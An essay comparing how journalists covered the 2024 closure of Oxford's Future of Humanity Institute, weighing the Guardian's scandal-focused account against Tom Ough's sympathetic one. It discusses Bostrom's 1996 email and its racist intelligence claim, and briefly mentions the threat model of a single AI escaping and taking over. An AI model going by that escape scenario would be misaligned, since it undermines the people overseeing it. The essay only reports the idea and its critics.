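# How journalists told the story of the Future of Humanity Institute's closure

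## The institute, its closure and what reporters had to work with

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and led it until Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024. It became known for its work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential.

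The Guardian presented FHI's closure as the fall of an institute tied to discredited ideas and scandals. The journalist Tom Ough, first in the magazine Asterisk and then at greater length in a 2025 book, presented it as the loss of a gifted institute that had fallen out with its university. Both accounts rely partly on a small set of documents, and FHI's own people wrote the longest of them.

### What FHI was

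In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had turned to futurism and philanthropy, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest donation in the university's history. A small part of it went to Bostrom's project. Ough's November 2024 Asterisk article, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, described this seed grant as enough to pay a few people for three years. Oxford housed the new institute in its Faculty of Philosophy, so FHI had to hire staff and receive grants through the Faculty's administration.

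Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who was among Bostrom's first recruits and stayed to the end, wrote the fullest record of what followed. His *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is the institute's official history (the Final Report). He counted three salaried researchers besides the director in the early years and around 40 staff at the peak, just before the pandemic. Funding grew faster than staff numbers. Martin's funding came to £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, made a single grant of £13.3 million, and the donation behind it was then the largest in the Faculty's history.

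On its first website, FHI said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". Sandberg said the staff looked for important topics that other academics neglected, tried to show that research on them could make progress, and handed them on once a field had formed. AI is the clearest example. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. He and his colleagues argued that a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily behave well, and would probably behave dangerously unless its designers took care to prevent it. A programme on the governance of AI followed in 2017, became FHI's largest team, and left Oxford in 2021 as an independent organisation.

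Other work dealt with extinction directly. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used fossil evidence to set an upper limit on the rate at which natural hazards alone would wipe out humans. The limit is low, which strengthens the case that human activity is the greater danger.

### Three movements

Much of the argument about FHI concerns its ties to three schools of thought, and the ties differ in kind.

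Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to find the ways of doing the most good. FHI was linked to it partly through Ord, a philosopher who worked there for most of its existence and helped found the movement. *The Misfit Prodigy*, the chapter on FHI in Ough's book *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), traced the movement's beginnings to Ord's meeting in 2009 with William MacAskill, then a graduate student, and to the charity they set up, whose members give away a tenth of their income. Sandberg wrote that effective altruists adopted FHI's concern with existential risk, while FHI adopted their habit of choosing topics by asking where an extra researcher would make the most difference. From 2021 FHI also shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

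Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. One of its founding arguments comes from a paper Bostrom published in 2003, before FHI existed. Bostrom argued that the universe holds enough matter and energy to support an enormous number of worthwhile lives, so every year these resources go unused is a loss, but extinction would forfeit all of those future lives. Anyone who wants to maximise total future good should therefore care far more about humanity surviving than about its expanding quickly. Sandberg named this paper as the impetus for FHI's research on how large the future could be.

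The institute's connection to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to radically extend human lifespan and abilities, was older and had loosened by the time the institute closed. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and he and Sandberg both belonged to the Extropians, an online transhumanist community of the 1990s. FHI's first large project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, was about the ethics of enhancing human abilities. By about 2010 the institute had moved most of its effort to catastrophic risk and AI. Sandberg kept some of the enhancement research going and was still debating transhumanism in public in February 2023.

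### The last years in dates

The dates of the freeze, the contract decision and the closure come from the notice that replaced the Future of Humanity Institute's website (the closing statement). The other two dates below come from the web page where Bostrom (2023) apologised for an old email.

- 2020: the Faculty halted FHI's hiring and fundraising (the freeze).
- January 2023: a racist message that Bostrom had sent to a mailing list in 1996 became public (the 1996 email).
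- August 2023: Oxford told Bostrom, after an investigation, that it did not consider him a racist.
- Late 2023: the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff.
- 16 April 2024: Oxford closed FHI.

### FHI's own documents

The closing statement is four paragraphs long. According to Ough, Ord posted it after an evening in an Oxford pub that the staff called the institute's wake. Most of the statement is about the institute's achievements. FHI claimed a part in the "germination" of ten ideas, including existential risk, effective altruism and longtermism. The statement ends with the organisations and former staff who would carry on the work.

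Only the third paragraph deals with the closure, in four sentences. FHI states there that it had faced "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty, that the Faculty had imposed the freeze and decided against renewing the contracts, and that on 16 April "the Institute was closed down". Readers will conclude from this sequence that the Faculty starved the institute and then closed it, and FHI presumably meant them to. But the paragraph does not explain why the Faculty acted as it did. It does not mention the 1996 email, the investigation or any conduct by FHI that might have exhausted the Faculty's patience, and its last sentence does not identify who closed the institute.

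The Final Report runs to some ninety pages, many of them photographs and research summaries, and Sandberg warned at the outset that it "will not be unbiased, nor complete". He gave the final years two pages, in which he described "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He also explained how this happened, which the closing statement did not. In his account, an institute that wanted to move quickly depended on an organisation with rigid rules and slow decisions. His example is a small grant that both the funder and the university had already approved. FHI's administrators still had to read and write 308 emails before the money reached the institute's account. FHI lost its lead researchers and most promising juniors because of the freeze, he added, and much of the £13.3 million grant remained unspent.

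Sandberg also took some of the blame. Under the heading "Where we failed", he wrote that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" to build a stable relationship with the Faculty. It made several serious missteps with other parts of the university because its staff misjudged how people would take a message. It also kept the informal habits of a small group for too long as it grew. These admissions come forty pages after the passage on suffocation, and a reporter in a hurry could easily miss them.

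The two documents use identical sentences about the freeze, the closure and FHI's founding, so they don't count as independent accounts. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* was deposited in Oxford's research repository on 12 April 2024, according to the repository, four days before the closure, which Sandberg nonetheless described in the past tense. FHI had settled its version of events before the news broke. It has since added links to both of Ough's pieces beneath the closing statement, but none to the Guardian's.

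### What Oxford told reporters

Oxford said much less publicly. Its press office gave one statement to Daily Nous, a blog about academic philosophy, and another to the Guardian.

Oxford wrote to Daily Nous that it "has taken the difficult decision to close" FHI, which it described as a research centre in the Faculty. It praised the institute's contribution to the study of the future of humanity, thanked the research team, and said it expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue working in the field. Cherwell, the student newspaper, received the same text without the final sentence and printed it in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*.

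The version Oxford gave the Guardian is cooler. It keeps the praise and the prediction about other researchers but leaves out the thanks to the team and any mention of the Faculty or the difficulty of the decision. Oxford instead included a sentence about procedure: "We regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research". After such consideration, it continued, "the decision was made".

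Neither text contains a reason. Oxford came closest with the word "structures", which may hint that the trouble lay in how FHI fitted into the university, but the word could apply to a closure for almost any reason. Oxford neither confirmed nor disputed the freeze, and it did not mention Bostrom. Its praise for the research is weak evidence against the idea that it closed FHI out of distaste for the subject, because universities tend to speak well of what they shut. When Ough later sent the university detailed questions, Oxford answered with the statement it had already given the Guardian.

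Reporters therefore had one explanation on the record, from the party that had lost, and no rival explanation to set against it.

### The first reports

Of the reports, 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* relied most heavily on the closing statement. The technology site quoted all four sentences about the closure in one block, followed by the list of ideas that FHI claimed to have helped create. It attributed the words properly, but readers would have learned little beyond FHI's account.

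The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* drew on the Final Report instead. The AI news site reported that, according to Sandberg, bureaucratic hurdles led to the decision to close FHI. That goes further than his text, which describes years of obstruction and then the closure but never states the Faculty's grounds. The site also gave a section to the report's admissions and reported that more effort in university politics might have prevented the closure.

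The local paper, the Oxford Times, kept more distance from the institute's account. It used phrases such as "the institute says" and wrote that Sandberg "claimed" suffocation by bureaucracy. It repeated Bostrom's remark to the Guardian about "death by bureaucracy" and printed Oxford's second statement in full. That was about as balanced as the material allowed, but because Oxford's statement explains nothing, FHI's explanation filled most of the space.

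Cherwell was the first of these to look outside the documents for context. It reported FHI's complaint about the Faculty and quoted Sandberg's admission about university politics, then covered the 1996 email and the fraud case against Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and prominent backer of effective altruism. The phrase in its headline came from Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who had become one of the movement's fiercest critics. Cherwell did not claim that any of this had caused the closure, but many readers will have drawn that connection because the story put the accusation at the top and the scandals in the middle.

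Both Oxford papers also mentioned Elon Musk, whose money had supported AI research at FHI in 2015, and the Oxford Times did so in its opening sentence. Neither mentioned Open Philanthropy, by far the more important funder.

Even hostile writers took their facts from FHI. Biopolitical Times' *End of the Future of Humanity*, a commentary from a group critical of human genetic modification, called effective altruism, longtermism, genetic enhancement and transhumanism "an interlocking bouquet of pernicious ideologies". It quoted the Final Report to describe the institute's goal, but not very carefully, because the words about pursuing "the big questions in a transdisciplinary way" come from a sentence in which Sandberg was complaining that other institutes promise this and rarely do it.

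The journal Nature did not mention the quarrel with the Faculty in its headline. In *Future of Humanity Institute shuts*, a news piece of 2 May, Adam (2024) asked what would come next for "deep future" research, in which people from several disciplines hope to predict and prevent threats to humanity.

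## The Guardian's account: an institute discredited by its ideas and scandals

The Guardian published two articles about the closure, nine days apart and by different writers. The first, a news report, focused on FHI's most famous admirer. The second, a long feature, linked the institute's end to racism, a cryptocurrency fraud and a boardroom fight at an AI company, and made much more serious accusations.

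### The news report

Nick Robins-Early's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher* (2024) appeared on 19 April, three days after the closure. He introduced Bostrom as one of Elon Musk's "favorite philosophers". He wrote that Musk had given FHI £1 million in 2015 through a sister organisation and had promoted Bostrom's ideas online for nearly a decade. The subheading quoted Bostrom's explanation for the closure, "death by bureaucracy".

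Robins-Early called the closure a further blow to effective altruism and longtermism, and recounted the scandals that had already hurt both. He quoted the Centre for Effective Altruism, which in January 2023 had condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words". He also summarised the criticism that longtermism's followers apply an extreme calculus to the world, neglect present problems such as poverty and climate change, and veer into authoritarian ideas. His example was the "freedom tag" in one of Bostrom's papers, a device that everyone would wear so that AI could watch them and report suspicious behaviour to the police.

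Robins-Early set Bostrom's explanation for the closure beside a list of reasons to think badly of him, but did not claim that Oxford closed FHI because of its ideas. Some readers drew that conclusion themselves. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist who teaches a course on catastrophic risk, quoted the report in his newsletter that month. He asked why FHI had closed and suggested that perhaps "folks recognized the flaws" in longtermism, citing Robins-Early's summary of the criticism as evidence. The Guardian added Oxford's comment on 21 April, two days after publication.

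Robins-Early also treated the Final Report as Bostrom's words, though Sandberg wrote it. The complaint about suffocation by bureaucracy could sound like an excuse coming from the institute's director, but it deserves a little more credit coming from a colleague who also listed the institute's failings. Robins-Early also described FHI as "dedicated to" longtermism and to ideas such as effective altruism, but FHI was founded before these movements and helped to produce them. It was about four years old when Ord met MacAskill, and the word "longtermism" came later still.

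In his book, Ough accused the Guardian of "making the most of Musk's single donation" in this article in order to invoke "its favourite folk devil". He has a point about the money. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant was more than thirteen times as large as Musk's donation, and Robins-Early mentioned it, but not in the headline. Musk's enthusiasm for Bostrom was real, however, and Ough himself had called it "a reputational hazard for FHI" in his Asterisk article. Ough made the complaint only in the book, and its note cites only the news report, so it does not address the feature.

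### The feature and its main charge

The journalist Andrew Anthony (2024) went much further in *‘Eugenics on steroids’*, writing of a "cult-like following" and a series of controversies around Bostrom and the institute: the 1996 email, Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud, and the brief removal of Sam Altman as head of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

Anthony took his title from Émile Torres, who he reported considers the work of FHI and its offshoots a "noxious ideology" and "eugenics on steroids". Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population by influencing who has children, and in the twentieth century it served to justify forced sterilisation. Torres had used both phrases in early 2023, in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. Torres argued there that the racist, classist and ableist attitudes of the old eugenicists recur throughout longtermist writing.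 Torres also predicted that if powerful people in rich countries carried out the longtermist programme, they would bring about much the same society that those eugenicists had wanted, but left defending this to a later article.

The feature applied the essay's criticism of longtermism as a whole to FHI's work, but much of the evidence doesn't support that narrower criticism. Torres's examples included the blogger Scott Alexander and the podcaster Sam Harris, neither of whom was on FHI's staff. Research on extinction rates or AI governance also has nothing to do with heredity. The remaining evidence concerns Bostrom and, to a lesser degree, Sandberg.

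That case is still substantial, because it covers nearly three decades. As a student, Bostrom wrote in an email that he believed black people were less intelligent than white people. Six years later, in a founding paper on existential risk, he discussed the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children. He then set up an institute whose first large project was about enhancing human abilities. When the email surfaced in 2023, he had an obvious opportunity to say that its central claim was false, and he didn't take it. Torres therefore refuses to dismiss the email as a clumsy youthful mistake. On this view, it was an early, unguarded statement of an outlook that ranks people by intelligence, which Bostrom later carried into a rich and influential movement.

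### The 1996 email

Bostrom was 23 and a graduate student at the London School of Economics when he wrote to the Extropians' mailing list, in a discussion of offensive ways of communicating. According to Ough, he said he had always liked "the uncompromisingly objective way of speaking", and that the more repugnant a correct statement sounded, the more it appealed to him. His example was the claim that black people are less intelligent than white people. He wrote that he liked the sentence and thought it true, explaining that he meant a difference in average IQ and might have the facts wrong. He added that he did not dislike black people or want others to treat them badly. But he said most people would hear the sentence as a declaration of hatred, which he wrote out using a racial slur. He concluded that such bluntness might be a poor strategy outside the list.

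Anthony wrote that Bostrom had used the slur and had argued that white people were more intelligent. Both statements are accurate, but the first omits that Bostrom used the slur in a sentence he was disowning. That context helps Bostrom less than it might seem to, because the claim about intelligence was his own.

### The passage on "dysgenic pressures"

The second piece of evidence is a short section of a long paper, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which lists disasters that could befall humanity. Bostrom called sudden extinction a "bang" and a future in which people survive but never reach their potential a "crunch". He named four crunches, one of which was "dysgenic" pressures (the quotation marks are his).

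Anthony quoted from the first of the section's four paragraphs. In it, Bostrom wrote that an advanced society may depend on having enough intellectually talented people, and that "in some places" such people seem to have fewer children. He added that humans might evolve over a long period into "a less brainy but more fertile species".

Anthony left out the other three, which support the opposite conclusion. Bostrom wrote that IQ scores had risen dramatically over the past century, though it was unclear whether people had become more able. He expected that genetic engineering would soon let parents choose genes associated with intelligence, health and long life. Natural evolution, he argued, was much too slow to have a significant effect before other developments made the issue irrelevant. He ended his discussion of crunches by judging them much less likely than bangs.

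Bostrom raised this danger and then set it aside, but readers who knew the passage only from the feature would probably think he was warning about it. Other critics had already read it that way. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* reported in 2023 that he had listed dysgenic pressures as an existential threat. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Transhumanism is Eugenics for Educated White Liberals* (2023) went further, saying he hoped to increase "eugenic pressures" to produce an intellectually superior race, though he expresses no such hope in the 2002 section.

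The full text doesn't clear him, though. He accepted that inherited intelligence was a reasonable concern, and he was unworried partly because he thought parents would soon be able to select for it. Truthdig reported that he and Sandberg repeated the claim about IQ and fertility in a 2017 book chapter, citing three papers from the 1970s and 1980s in support. One of those papers stated that nonwhite people had more children and lower test scores. Citing a paper for one finding doesn't commit anyone to the rest of it, but this was a poor source to cite for someone who had written that email, and it is better evidence for Torres than the 2002 passage.

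The passage does not mention race. Torres found a racial meaning in the words "in some places", because white people at the time tended to have fewer children than other groups. But the words fit a difference between more and less educated people in the same country just as well. Longtermists had already objected to how Torres quoted Bostrom. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, a reply to two earlier essays, accused Torres of selective quotation, citing a sentence by Bostrom quoted without its opening qualifier.

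Much also depends on what counts as eugenics. Biopolitical Philosophy applied the word to any effort to produce more people with socially valued traits and fewer without them, whoever makes the choice. By that definition Bostrom supports eugenics, since he favours letting parents select embryos for some enhancements as well as against disease. The definition also covers many bioethicists, and perhaps the clinics that already screen embryos. If the word implies coercion or a racial purpose, the evidence against Bostrom is much weaker. Torres acknowledged that Bostrom had called racism "unacceptable" and that an introduction to transhumanism he mostly wrote had condemned the coercion of the old eugenics programmes, but argued that the record showed otherwise.

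### The apology and the investigation

Torres came across the email in 2022 and wrote to everyone in the discussion. One of them confirmed that it was genuine. Torres also asked Sandberg, who apparently warned Bostrom. On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published the email himself, with an apology. Sandberg posted the document on Twitter and added that the email had become "significantly more offensive in the current cultural context". Several people replied that it would have been just as shocking in the 1990s.

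In the apology, Bostrom wrote that he completely repudiated the email, that it did not represent his views "then or now", and that he had first apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He called it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care sometimes leads to differences in cognitive capacity, and he named charities he had donated to. He wrote that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was "not my area of expertise" and left the matter to others.

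Critics focused on that last answer. Anthony wrote that Bostrom had "conspicuously failed to withdraw his central contention regarding race and intelligence". This is slightly too strong, because repudiating a whole email seems to include repudiating its claims. But when Bostrom went on to set out his views, he declined to say that this claim was false. His "then or now" is also hard to reconcile with the email, in which he said he thought the claim was true.

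Critics also objected to the apology's tone. Torres wanted an apology to show that the writer understood the harm, felt remorse and would take concrete steps to put things right, but saw almost no sign that Bostrom understood the harm. Bostrom had opened by complaining that somebody was digging for "embarrassing materials" and had predicted "smear campaigns". The Center for Genetics and Society's *The transhumanist philosopher, Silicon Valley money, and lab-made gametes* called the apology "odd and insufficient". On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on *Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* thought Bostrom was mainly doing damage control over the slur and had neglected the people he was apologising to.

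Some readers there took his side. Under another post, *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, a self-described black Nigerian in Britain commented that they thought slightly better of Bostrom afterwards because he had not pretended to hold more acceptable views than he did. This defence is awkward because it assumes the critics had understood his views correctly.

Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and Ough reported that it forbade him to contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. On 10 August 2023 the university told him that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that it considered his apology sincere. This is the strongest reply to the charge of racism, because it came from his employer after an investigation, when clearing him was not the easy choice. But the published text is an extract that Bostrom chose and placed under his apology.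 In it, the university credits him with acknowledging the distress he had caused, which he does not do in the January apology, so he presumably told the investigators more than he had said in public. The extract also doesn't mention the claim about race and intelligence, so it does not answer the critics' main objection to the apology.

### Bankman-Fried and OpenAI

The feature's other two scandals are connected to FHI mostly through effective altruism. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business collapsed in late 2022, and an American court sentenced him to 25 years in prison less than three weeks before FHI closed. Cherwell connected him to the institute through his friend MacAskill. Ough described a closer connection, writing that in the summer of 2022 people from FHI's building, including its own staff, were going back and forth to the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried and his allies were planning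 to spend heavily on longtermist causes. Ord was apparently one of the few who held back. The trips reflect on the staff's judgement, but Ough did not suggest that any of them knew about the fraud.

The OpenAI episode is less closely connected to the institute. The company's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. Some of the directors who voted against him had ties to effective altruism, and Altman had once praised *Superintelligence*. Anthony could fairly use the affair to show how far ideas about dangerous AI had spread, but it is very weak evidence against an institute in Oxford.

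In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan made a related objection to Torres's wider work. Brennan granted that transhumanists, effective altruists and longtermists often argue from shared assumptions, but said Torres writes as if anyone who holds one of these views must hold them all. Anthony's feature has a similar weakness when it moves from FHI to a movement, and then to that movement's most notorious donor.

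### One critic and a missing warning

Torres is the only critic Anthony quoted. Torres also found the email, supplied the headline, and gave Anthony the hearsay that the email had been "the last straw" for Oxford's philosophers. Torres is a former longtermist who deeply regrets having been one. None of this makes the charge wrong, and Torres had taken care to confirm that the email was real. The charge was fairly common among critics of genetic enhancement, and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru had been calling longtermism "eugenics under a different name" before Torres wrote the Truthdig essay. But a reader of the feature could not tell whether the charge was a common opinion or one person's campaign.

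Anthony also wrote that FHI shut down "without warning", although he reported the freeze in the same article. The phrase is true for the public but badly misleading about the staff, who had lived with the freeze for more than three years. Describing the closure as sudden also invites readers to look for a recent scandal behind it.

### Like-minded readings

The Center for Genetics and Society, which publishes Biopolitical Times, welcomed the closure as "good news for the future of humanity". In a commentary the week after the closure, it recommended the "Guardian obituary" for digging up "some of the dirt". Given the date, it must have meant the news report. It later reposted the opening of Anthony's feature on its website. The group guessed that Bankman-Fried's disgrace "might have affected the University's attitude" but offered no evidence. It also said that Bostrom apparently still believes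 what he wrote in 1996. The group had criticised his support for genetic enhancement since at least 2006, long before either scandal, so its agreement with the Guardian does not independently confirm the newspaper's account.

Drezner also quoted the feature, including the passages on the email and on dysgenic pressures, and commented, "So that all sounds horrible." His own complaint was that few organised interests concern themselves with existential risk, so a handful of billionaires can shape the whole discussion. He wanted philanthropic foundations to pay for better ideas. Becker (2025), in *More Everything Forever*, criticised the billionaires themselves and treated their visions of space settlement and superintelligent machines as a bid for power.

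## Tom Ough's account: a gifted institute at odds with its university

Tom Ough told the story through people who had worked at the institute. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) reuses most of his Asterisk article, with additions and cuts that change the account.

### Whom he interviewed

For the article, Ough spoke to Bostrom, Sandberg and five other named former staff members. Tanya Singh held senior operations jobs for five years and was at times Bostrom's assistant. Niel Bowerman was assistant director from 2015 to 2017. Lewis Hammond and Jan Kulveit were researchers who joined shortly before the pandemic, and Owen Cotton-Barratt ran a programme for young scholars. Ough also quoted several people anonymously, including a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism and an academic from another Oxford department.

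Nobody speaks for the Faculty in either version of Ough's account. Chris Timpson, who became its chair in 2018, declined to comment, and the university sent only its standard statement. The academic from the other department had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for FHI, but that is second-hand. In the book, Ough added an academic with links to the Faculty, who sided with FHI and said that paperwork had killed the institute.

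Ough had many more sources than Anthony, who quoted a single critic in the Guardian feature, but nearly all of them were on FHI's side. They were well placed to describe what working there was like, but much less so to say how the Faculty saw the institute.

### Inside the institute

Bostrom designed FHI to protect its researchers from ordinary academic life. They did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in journals. He told Ough that he thought of his staff as jewels and wanted to build a setting that would let them "scintillate". In return they accepted temporary contracts and an ugly office block with few windows.

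This freedom came later than Ough's account suggests. According to Sandberg, the tiny early team produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, and its members felt strong pressure to write things that other academics would recognise. They also took on less relevant work for money. In a footnote, Ough mentioned one such job, insurance research for the company Amlin, and placed it "in the early days". Sandberg dated Amlin's £0.9 million in funding to 2013 to 2016, when *Superintelligence* was making the institute famous. FHI could choose its topics freely only once Open Philanthropy began giving it large, unrestricted grants in 2017.

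The room at the centre of the office was almost surrounded by whiteboards, and staff called it the "whiteboard panopticon". They used it to work on AI safety, how an interstellar war might go, and what music would be like with more than one dimension of time. One researcher was briefly overjoyed because he thought he had solved AI safety. Bostrom kept a running score for the institute on another board. It rose over the years and fell after setbacks, and he never explained how he calculated it.

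Bostrom mostly stayed out of this social life. He arrived in the afternoon, made a vegetable smoothie and worked alone into the small hours. Singh said she knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years, and that when she went in she found him thinking, almost perfectly still. In the book, Ough wrote that Bostrom kept these hours because they made it easier to stay in touch with his wife and young son, who lived in Montreal.

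Ough admired this concentration but also saw its drawbacks. By all accounts Bostrom spent little time on relations with the Faculty, and when Cotton-Barratt resigned in 2021, he criticised Bostrom's management.

Operations staff bore much of the burden of the researchers' freedom. Ough reported that Singh sometimes worked 22-hour days. In a tribute that Sandberg printed, Bostrom counted such days, "for weeks at an end", among his administrators' heroic efforts.

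Some former staff objected publicly to this kind of praise after the closure. One was grateful to the people who had kept FHI alive but did not want others to copy them, because the work had harmed their health, their families and sometimes their careers. Another had left partly because FHI praised people for working absurd hours instead of fixing whatever made the hours necessary, which this person thought it could have done in its earlier years. Ough described the long shifts as a consequence of the freeze. The freeze probably made them worse, but staff were already working long hours before it began.

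The contracts were also harsher than Ough's passing mention of them suggests. Sandberg wrote that they lasted two or three years and that perhaps 30% of recruits were offered an extension. He defended the system because Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so short contracts let FHI take a chance on unusual people. He also thought they filtered out careerists, though they must also have deterred many people with permanent posts or families to support, whatever their motives. The short contracts also affect how to read Ough's claim that FHI's alumni are part of its legacy, since an institute that parts with most of its recruits within three years will soon have many alumni.

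### The case for its legacy

Ough thought FHI's greatest strength was inventing ideas that other people went on to use. He relied partly on a list by Fin Moorhouse, a former research scholar, that included information hazards and the unilateralist's curse. An information hazard is true information that could cause harm if it spread, such as a method for making a pathogen more dangerous. The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of several well-meaning people can take a step that affects everyone. If each of them judges independently whether the step is wise, the chance that somebody will misjudge it and go ahead rises with the number of people.

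FHI also worked on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of aliens in such a large universe. Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord examined how uncertain scientists are about each step from lifeless planets to lasting civilisations. They concluded that the universe could easily be almost empty, even with optimistic guesses about life, and that the silence is therefore not very surprising.

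The introduction to the Asterisk article credits the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) with the concept of existential risk. That is too generous, because Bostrom set out the concept in a 2002 paper that FHI labels "pre-FHI" in its own reading list. Sandberg was more careful than Ough about credit. He wrote that FHI was often not the only early group working on a topic, and that many of its outside associates did most of the work of building the new fields. FHI could offer them a stable home at a famous university.

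Its work on AI began when few academics took the subject seriously. FHI hired its first two technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012. Ough wrote that its staff were among the first anywhere to run experiments on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, when others had only theorised about it. He gave three examples:

- Jan Leike, after a period at FHI, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the answers they prefer. By 2024, Ough wrote, every major language model depended on it.
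- Owain Evans and two research scholars helped create a test of whether language models give truthful answers, which major developers were still using when Ough wrote.
- Katja Grace, with Evans and others, began the project that became AI Impacts, an organisation that collects experts' forecasts about AI.

Leike did his best-known work after leaving FHI, so the institute deserves credit for giving him an early place to study the problem but not for the method. The forecasting work belongs much more clearly to FHI, which surveyed experts on machine intelligence as early as 2011. Sandberg noted that such surveys have since become common practice.

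Ough also pointed to FHI's influence on government. Several of its staff gave evidence to the British parliament, and Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord in a speech to the United Nations in 2021. Besides the AI governance team that had left to work independently, dozens of alumni went to AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. Towards the end, FHI began asking whether AI systems might one day have feelings or interests that people should respect. Ough wrote in the book that this idea had once seemed wacky but that people were now taking it more seriously.

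In the book only, Ough considered how much of this would have happened without FHI. He thought the world would still have developed AI governance and considered the welfare of digital minds, but later and with fewer trained people. This is more plausible than his claim, in both versions of his account, that the institute "seeded entire fields of study". He did not try to estimate the length of the delay, which would be very hard to do.

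### The critics in the book

In the Asterisk article, people criticised Bostrom's management and his apology for the 1996 email, but nobody criticised the research. Ough filled that gap in his book with the views of Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, who told him that much of its work was of low quality and "maybe even harmful" to people's understanding of global risk.

She objected to treating AI, disease and climate change as separate dangers, and thought researchers should look at the total risk in a society and at the institutions and incentives that keep raising it. Ough illustrated this with factory farming. People who study pandemics in isolation may recommend better protective equipment, while those who look at underlying causes will notice that crowded farms make new animal diseases more likely, and that a few companies take the profits while everybody shares the risk.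 Ough wrote that FHI's people usually accept the point but doubt that a small institute could get quick results by working on such causes.

FHI did study some causes of this kind. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI developers and showed how a winner-takes-all contest could push them to neglect safety. So Cremer's criticism fits the way FHI divided its teams better than it fits everything they wrote. She named no bad papers in the remarks Ough printed, so her charge of low quality can't be checked, but her argument about method doesn't depend on it.

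Seth Baum, of the think tank GCRI, had a narrower complaint about AI. Bostrom's most famous illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is asked to increase a factory's output and ends up turning the whole Earth into paperclip factories. Baum thought the idea of one system escaping and taking over had become outdated, because AI seemed to be developing as many different systems. He was describing the technology as of early 2025, and he allowed that it might change direction and make the old forecasts seem right again. He also thought it "a little harsh" to call them a mistake.

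FHI had published a version of this objection itself. In a long 2019 report, Drexler argued that advanced AI did not need to be a single agent with its own goals, and that a collection of specialised services could provide most of the same benefits. Baum was a friendly critic who had written a paper with Armstrong and others the same year. He told Ough that Bostrom and FHI had backed up their fame with serious research.

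Ough raised the most worrying objection himself. Sam Altman of OpenAI had called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. Ough suggested that people like Altman might have been less aware of the power of superintelligent machines if Bostrom had described it less vividly. If so, FHI may have encouraged the race it was warning about. Ough spent only a sentence on this possibility, but it is a problem for his whole case, because his best evidence of FHI's influence, including Altman's praise, is also evidence of the harm it may have done.

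Bostrom said it was "too early to tell" whether FHI had done good, and compared the question to asking the same of the French Revolution. He was confident only that the institute had helped humanity start thinking about these matters sooner.

### What changed between the two versions

The critics are the most important addition to the book, but there are two others that bear on the closure.

In a footnote, Ough reports a former staff member's recollection that in 2019 colleagues listed possible threats to FHI's survival in a shared online document and voted on them. Many suggested some kind of administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze. Someone else warned that too much research would end up in private online documents and never have a wider effect, and this document apparently met the same fate. The story rests on one anonymous person's account. If it is right, staff had seen the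 danger a year before the freeze. That is hard to reconcile with Ough's statement, a few pages earlier, that the freeze came "to the shock of FHI", although the timing may still have shocked them.

Ough's other addition is the claim that Oxford announced its Human-Centered AI Lab "within four months" of closing FHI, and that readers could assume the lab was designed as a replacement. The timing seems slightly wrong, because Daily Nous' *New “Human-Centered AI Lab” at Oxford* (2024) appeared on 6 September, more than four and a half months after the closure.

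The suggestion is weak. Ough quoted Oxford's promise of "big-picture thinking" about AI, which does sound like FHI. But he left out the first half of the sentence, which said that philosophers and technologists would turn philosophical concepts into open-source software. In the University of Oxford's *Launch of new Human-Centered AI Lab*, the lab's head, Philipp Koralus, talks about training people who can both philosophise and build things. Oxford did not mention FHI or human extinction there. The money came from the Cosmos Institute, a new non-profit whose founder also endowed Koralus's professorship. It is simpler to explain the lab as a donor's own project than as the university's substitute for FHI. The lab does show that the Faculty was still willing to house externally funded work on AI.

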